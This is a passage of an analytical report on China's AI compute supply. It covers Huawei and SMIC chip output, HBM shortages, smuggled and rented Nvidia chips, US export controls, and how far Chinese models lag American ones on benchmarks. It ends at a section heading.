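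Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a February 2026 Nikkei figure of under 20,000 wafers a month for all of China. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC during 2026. Even the low figure would probably be enough for Huawei's AI chips. At a 35% yield, the logic dies for 1.07 million Ascend 950s need roughly 4,000 wafers a month. Phone processors compete for the same machines, and every ten million of them need about 2,600 more wafers a month. SMIC can therefore be running at full capacity, with too little for many of its customers, while memory supply still determines how many Ascends Huawei can finish.

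### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's baseline for the next two years counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. It relies on estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The baseline assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output at first and 65% later, as rival Chinese designers take more, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Huawei would then make around one million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

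The 1% share stays low even though Chinese memory production grows quickly, because the main shortage changes. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM that each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total arithmetic** (the two multiplied) | about 200× | about 100× |
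| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** (usable HBM × bandwidth per gigabyte) | 71× | 32× |

Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is memory. By 2028 it will have far more, but Nvidia's new chips do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so each extra gigabyte adds less computing power for Huawei than it would for Nvidia. Huawei could put more logic beside each memory stack, as Nvidia does, but it would then need many more wafers from SMIC.

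Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can generate output (decode). Huawei chips using Chinese HBM supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. China is therefore less far behind in running models than in training them.

The 1% baseline probably underestimates Huawei's total output because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would keep making such chips. But in September 2026 Huawei listed a 960PR with memory four times slower than its sister chip's, which suggests that the 960PR won't use HBM either. Making a million 960PRs a year would add about a million H100e and raise Huawei's share to 2% of Nvidia's 2028 output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output. That much memory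 would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030, based on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that Chinese memory makers will process two million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, so even if Nvidia's output did not grow for the next two years, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

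On these optimistic assumptions, Huawei could still produce about twice as much compute in a single year as OpenAI was forecast to have at the end of 2026, though four years later. That would not be enough to win a race against an American laboratory that had kept growing. But if superintelligence needs no more compute than the leading laboratories have now, the limits on China's chips would delay a Chinese superintelligence but not prevent it.

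### Huawei's plan to catch up

Huawei accepts that its individual chips are weaker and argues that customers should judge the whole system. On 17 September 2026 it brought its plans forward. The Ascend 960DT, which was due in late 2027, will now go on sale in the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

Some press comparisons make these chips look worse than they are. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" speeds, which assume that developers have set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Most models don't work that way, and the "dense" speed is half as high. Tom's Hardware compares the 960DT's 2 petaflops with 4 for Nvidia's H200 from 2023, but the 4 is a sparse figure. At dense speeds the two chips are level. The table gives dense 8-bit figures throughout:

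| Chip | On sale | 8-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 19–22 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950. Epoch AI gave this as the gap for 2027, and McGuire had forecast a 17-fold gap for late that year. Huawei's 960DT would halve the gap if it arrives on time, but Huawei would still be far behind, since it does not pass Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, until 2029. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new dates into account and still put Huawei about four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030. They note that Huawei's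 plan targets a sevenfold gain over two generations in 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running models. The gain is 3.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's training figures use.

Huawei's planned memory bandwidth is much closer to Nvidia's, and the 980's would surpass Rubin's. But the memory still has to be made, and CXMT is only now starting on HBM3E. Without denser transistors, Huawei also has to get most of its extra computing power from larger dies, more dies in each package or circuits specialised for low precision. Larger dies bring back the yield problem it avoided with the 950.

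#### Clusters of thousands of chips

Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so tightly that they work almost like one machine. Huawei already sells a system that links 384, and it planned to ship a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 Ascend 950s in late 2026. A version with 15,488 Ascend 960s comes next, and Huawei says clusters will soon reach 100,000 chips. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks such engineering is narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

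On paper the 8,192-chip system has about 4,100 H100e, equal to 23 of Nvidia's B300 racks, but its chips are less evenly connected. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which probably counts both directions, so each chip can send about 1 TB/s. Huawei does not publish the figures that would show how much of that can reach distant chips.

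This design suits models made up of separate parts called experts, as many large ones are. Each piece of text needs only a few of the experts, and spreading them over many chips leaves each chip less to hold and compute. The messages between chips are very small, so their number matters more than the bandwidth of the links. A SuperPoD may run such models much better than one would expect from its individual chips, but outsiders have too few results from real use to tell.

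Larger systems also use more electricity and have more parts that can fail, and they don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make. If Huawei put every Ascend chip it makes in 2026 into 8,192-chip systems, it would have about 180 systems. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 960s would have the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in mid-2026.

#### Software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has been improving since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and Blablová and Rahman reported that developers found it unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek's researchers measured Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek also abandoned an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

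Better software could raise the output of every chip already installed. Epoch AI notes that changing the software used to run models has made a nearly fivefold difference on identical Nvidia hardware. Huawei has published much of the code for CANN, its chip software, and Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to help improve it, since they cannot buy enough Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, but considers it still years behind.

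Price may also help Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT's price rose by 60%, it would provide less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

#### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's long-term answer to the lack of EUV is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals take a short vertical path through the bond instead of a long route across the die. Hybrid bonding connects the layers by joining tiny copper pads directly. American export controls don't cover most of the machines for this, and YMTC, a Chinese memory company, already uses the method in its products.

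Huawei already sells the first chip with LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro. It is in the top model of the Mate 90 phones, launched on 1 October 2026, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei reports that this generation has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and can either run at a 13% higher clock speed or, when slowed down, use 41% less power. The chip still uses the older, less efficient kind of transistor. For 2031, Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. Industry insiders in Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) warned that such figures are not directly comparable with those for conventional processes.

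Phone chips are easier to stack than large AI chips. If 70% of a phone chip's dies are good and the factory bonds them without testing, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. For an 800 mm² die with a 12% yield, the share falls to about 1%. Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids much of that loss, but the factory still has to throw away seven dies in eight. AI chips are also harder to cool, because they use hundreds of watts while a phone processor uses about 10. Huawei does not plan to fold its Ascend AI chips into stacked layers until 2030. Nvidia reportedly intends to stack logic in 2028 using 1.6 nm-class dies, which would increase its density advantage from twofold to nearly fourfold.

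### What could overturn the forecast after 2030

A Chinese EUV machine would change China's chipmaking the most. In December 2025, sources told Reuters that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025, with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from second-hand machines. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The mirrors are one of the hardest parts to copy, because ASML's supplier, Zeiss, needs months to make and align them.

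Little progress has been visible since then. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date. That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source without switching it on, and said it needed three to five more years to commercialise the technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, early machines in one of ASML's later series had light sources of 125 to 150 watts, which were still too weak for mass production.

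In 2007, ASML's demonstration EUV machines used light sources of about 10 watts, and chipmakers did not adopt EUV for volume production until about 12 years later, around 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the technology works and have finished machines to study. But even if a Chinese prototype made working chips in 2030, it would take several more years for factories to get enough machines to affect the supply of AI chips.

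Until then, output depends on DUV machines, which China mostly imports. Chinese chipmakers have bought 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines since 2012, including 270 of a model that can make 7 nm-class chips, according to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group (cited in Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). Nobody outside China knows how many are running or how many make memory and simpler chips instead of AI processors. Nikkei reported that China aims to increase production at 7 nm and below to 100,000 wafers a month within a year or two, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has complained that some machines would stand idle in 2026 because the company had not obtained the accompanying equipment.

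China's replacement for these machines is at an early stage. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. ASML sells about 130 a year. A source told Reuters that the Chinese machines still needed testing and were far behind ASML's. In September an analyst at the bank UBS put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft wants a ban on all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, in line with the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress. It also wants limits on parts and repairs for the machines at advanced factories. Because China still depends on foreign machines, such a ban could push SMIC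 below even the present forecasts.

Looser export controls would help China sooner than a new machine would. Beijing asked Washington in 2025 to relax the limits on HBM, and Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough of it Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. The forecast also assumes that Nvidia's supply keeps growing. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which China claims, and a blockade or war there could shrink Nvidia's output much faster than Huawei could expand its own.

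## Chips that China buys, smuggles or rents abroad

Because Huawei cannot make enough chips, Chinese AI companies still depend on Nvidia's. They buy some legally, get others through smugglers and rent many more in foreign data centres. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, thinks smuggling and renting may supply more than half of their compute, according to World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips that it had bought legally or made itself, plus 660,000 from smugglers. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent about a million more abroad, which would bring smuggling and renting to 58% of the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts their share at about 45%, with renting slightly ahead of smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will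 hit China's AI industry hard*.

### Legal sales

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links but about the same computing speed. A year later BIS dropped the limit on links and judged chips by computing performance. BIS said both sets of rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

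Nvidia met the new limit with its next chip for China, the H20, by making it much slower at arithmetic. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI counts as only about 220,000 H100e. They paid around $80,000 per H100e, more than twice the estimated cost per H100e of Colossus 2, including its buildings. The money went largely toward the H20's fast memory. The Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but by then Beijing had its own doubts and soon restricted imports.

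In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. Those chips alone would have added more compute than all the H20s. Nvidia then reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had the approvals and would restart.

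However, few H200s seem to have reached mainland data centres. Hindustan Times reported around the start of December that China was still in effect blocking them to make companies use Chinese chips, and that a large number were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing may be wavering, as Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026) cites a September report by The Information that it was willing to let firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba buy an Nvidia chip. So part of China's shortage is Beijing's own choice, and it could ease that part within months if Washington kept approving sales.

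### Smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the diversions and once from the sales.

On the export side, it listed the indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the indictment, they explicitly place only $510 million of that hardware in China. Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests that another 111,000 H100e are missing from its data centres.

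Epoch AI reduced the figures from these cases to allow for exaggeration and error, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the others, for a total of 190,000 H100e. If 80% of that is accurate, and investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each input from a range, gave a median of 530,000.

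The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It puts the rate between 10% and 80%. In the rough calculation, 10% would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100e and 80% would mean 190,000.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Newspapers had found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but annual sales per dealer could range from about 200 chips to 12,000. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining it with the other method gave an overall median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's compute excluding rented chips, or closer to a quarter including them. The two methods share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

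Other evidence points to a trade of similar size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS thought the data were probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e smuggled was lower than Epoch AI's, mainly because ChinaTalk assumed that fewer of the chips were Nvidia's newest.

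Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they go next, so a server that travels through a third country can appear in one country's records but not the other's.

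Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. It may be harder now, since the authorities have disrupted several large operations and Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips.

### Renting, and the Megaspeed affair

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to get any hardware across a border, and such renting was mostly legal until November 2026. BIS had advised that the export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because it is a service and the provider ships nothing to the customer. The exception was a Chinese customer that used more than half of a data centre's capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

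ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot all use data centres outside China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) covered. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Those totals cover every data centre in the country, so they don't show how much Chinese companies used.

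Megaspeed is suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers and letting chips be diverted to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the missing compute on the difference of 50,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that investigators have not established that the chips went to China. Singapore is also investigating.

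American officials opened their inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, so suppliers now need a licence they will probably not get. Shortly before that, Huang resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated him hours before BIS acted, and Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

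McGuire pointed out that Megaspeed's listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to goods made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips. But Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS insists any export of advanced AI chips to the company is now illegal.

### The rule of November 2026

A week before the Megaspeed listing, BIS issued a rule that extends export controls to renting chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a covered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it changes how it uses them to give a covered company that much access.

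A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives a conversion that leads to the same number. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated near 36,000, so about 330 are enough. An installation that small needs less than a megawatt of power. Colossus 2 had nearly 1,500 times as much compute in mid-2026. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough compute for experiments, but far too little in one place to train a frontier model.

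The rule covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to National Law Review (2026), data centres that share workloads count as one, and the rule is expected to take effect on 19 November. Providers that already serve covered companies then have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

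The rule leaves several routes open. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule could become anything from a near-ban to a permit system. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show a user. It also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, although BIS treats a data centre's refusal to provide information as a warning sign. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy in China, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might still lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

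The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without such a law.

If BIS refuses most applications, the loss will be large. Replacing a million rented H100e would take about 14 months of Huawei's entire output at its 2026 rate. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both companies are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer in reserve.

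China's Commerce Ministry responded within a day, threatening unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. China's most obvious means of retaliation is rare earths, metals that chipmakers need in small quantities. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of those required for semiconductors. The dispute comes at an awkward time for both sides because their trade truce expires in January 2027. Miller points out in *The chip war’s next battleground* that their November summit in Shenzhen ended without an extension.

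### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

Few people on either side deny that China is short of chips today, but the two sides disagree about how the shortage will affect Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

The best evidence that controls work comes from China's chip factories. According to the analyst Gregory Allen, quoted by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022 at the latest, but the controls kept its output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. Huawei is also falling further behind Nvidia. McGuire projected in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's compute output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, even if it made five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025.

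Chinese chipmakers' growing share of their home market doesn't prove that export controls have backfired. Huawei's share of AI processor sales in China doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Beijing itself raised Chinese chipmakers' share by keeping Nvidia out, and if the market is small, they could supply 90% of it while China remained severely short of processors.

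Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* cites the growth of China's state chip funds, from $29 billion in 2019 to $47.5 billion in 2024. But China already wanted its own chip industry and launched the first fund, worth $22 billion, in 2014, well before the controls on AI chips. The growth is therefore weaker evidence against the controls than it looks.

An article in American Affairs argues that, contrary to a common claim, China's chip industry did not always pursue self-reliance, but that the AI contest with the United States is now driving it towards Chinese tools. Export controls gave firms that had been content with foreign machines a reason to help Chinese toolmakers improve. The controls also cost American companies more than $150 billion in market value, according to Federal Reserve research cited by Lawfare, and lower sales can mean less money for research.

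Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese firms can access under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. The stricter one stops smuggling and unlicensed renting, and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
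|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Stricter | 12× | 17× | 5× |

On these projections, strict controls slow China for the rest of the decade even if the critics are entirely right that they turn slow growth in Chinese chipmaking into fast growth. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would leave China with much less compute in the years before that. The critics' case is better for the 2030s, when further American restrictions would have little effect on a China with its own large chip industry.

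### Exposure to a Taiwan shock

A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut both China and the United States off from TSMC's factories. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to count the chips inside parts, machines and finished goods as well as those bought directly. Epoch AI then modelled the effects of a Taiwan crisis and of a break in trade between the two countries.

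Bloomberg Economics also found that China would lose more than the United States, though by a smaller margin. In its model of a US-China war over Taiwan, which Insurance Journal (2026) published, first-year output falls by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, a ratio of about 1.7. This estimate and the previous one measure different things, since a war would disrupt far more than chips.

Both estimates are for whole economies, and the comparison may be reversed for frontier AI. American laboratories depend on Taiwan's factories, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry. SMIC could keep making Huawei's chips in China if it still had materials and spare parts. But the Nvidia chips that China smuggles and rents also come from Taiwan, so China would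 get no new ones.

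## What Chinese laboratories achieve with less compute

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but their best models have stayed within months of the American frontier. If compute alone determined progress, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips would be about a year behind, at the growth rate that Davidson and Houlden estimate. DeepSeek does not publish its total, but it probably has well under a tenth of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. If it is less than a year behind, it must be getting more out of each chip than OpenAI does, or using work that others have paid for.

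### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month estimate

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, an open-weight model, in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the larger version, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept one benchmark, PortBench, entirely private. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, uses reasoning puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

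CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by 14, so V4 would have about a 39% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving. The closest American match for V4 was GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

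The gap depends heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
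| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was about level with American models that were only two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap, whereas CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI's report addresses part of this criticism by explaining that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up.

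CAISI's weighting is easier to criticise. It counts each domain equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The three benchmarks on which V4 did worst, out of nine, therefore carry about half the total weight. An equally defensible weighting would give a shorter lag.

### Why the measures disagree

In March 2026 the American model Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead, but visitors mostly judge answers to everyday questions, which both models handle well. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*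 (2026), but the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. In October the state newspaper China Daily was still reporting a gap of "around 3 percent", the lowest on record.

Chinese models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's fit that pattern closely. Ihle thinks the laboratories may be unintentionally training their models for the public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that they also have a financial incentive to score well, because a high place on a well-known index directly affects their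 share prices. The same article notes that many AI companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks where they lag.

Some tests are also now so easy that they no longer distinguish between the leading models. When every model scores above 90% on school mathematics, the scores can't show a real gap in ability.

### Kimi K3 and later models

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and the five-week-old Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes. The first, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to coding and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The second, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates general ability much as CAISI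 does.

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 a month before K3 and followed with GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about equal to a model that OpenAI had released in December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity skills. In the newest comparison, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Ahmed looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November.

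| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis, by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity only, by Barry | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ahmed | up to 9 |

The figure of 1.2 to 1.6 months is the outlier, as K3 did much worse on harder and less familiar tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), British and American government testers asked K3 to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of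 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

The other estimates of the lag range from about four to nine months and show no clear trend. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap for open-weight models narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but this is weaker evidence of catching up than it seems, because the second evaluation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak points. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are also hard to compare over time, because its method changed between August and November. In August, GLM-5.3 and K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity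 Gains*. In November, under the new method, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, as METR found, a six-month lag covers as much progress as a year's lag used to. Comparisons of released models also miss some of the American lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it.

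### How the gap stays small

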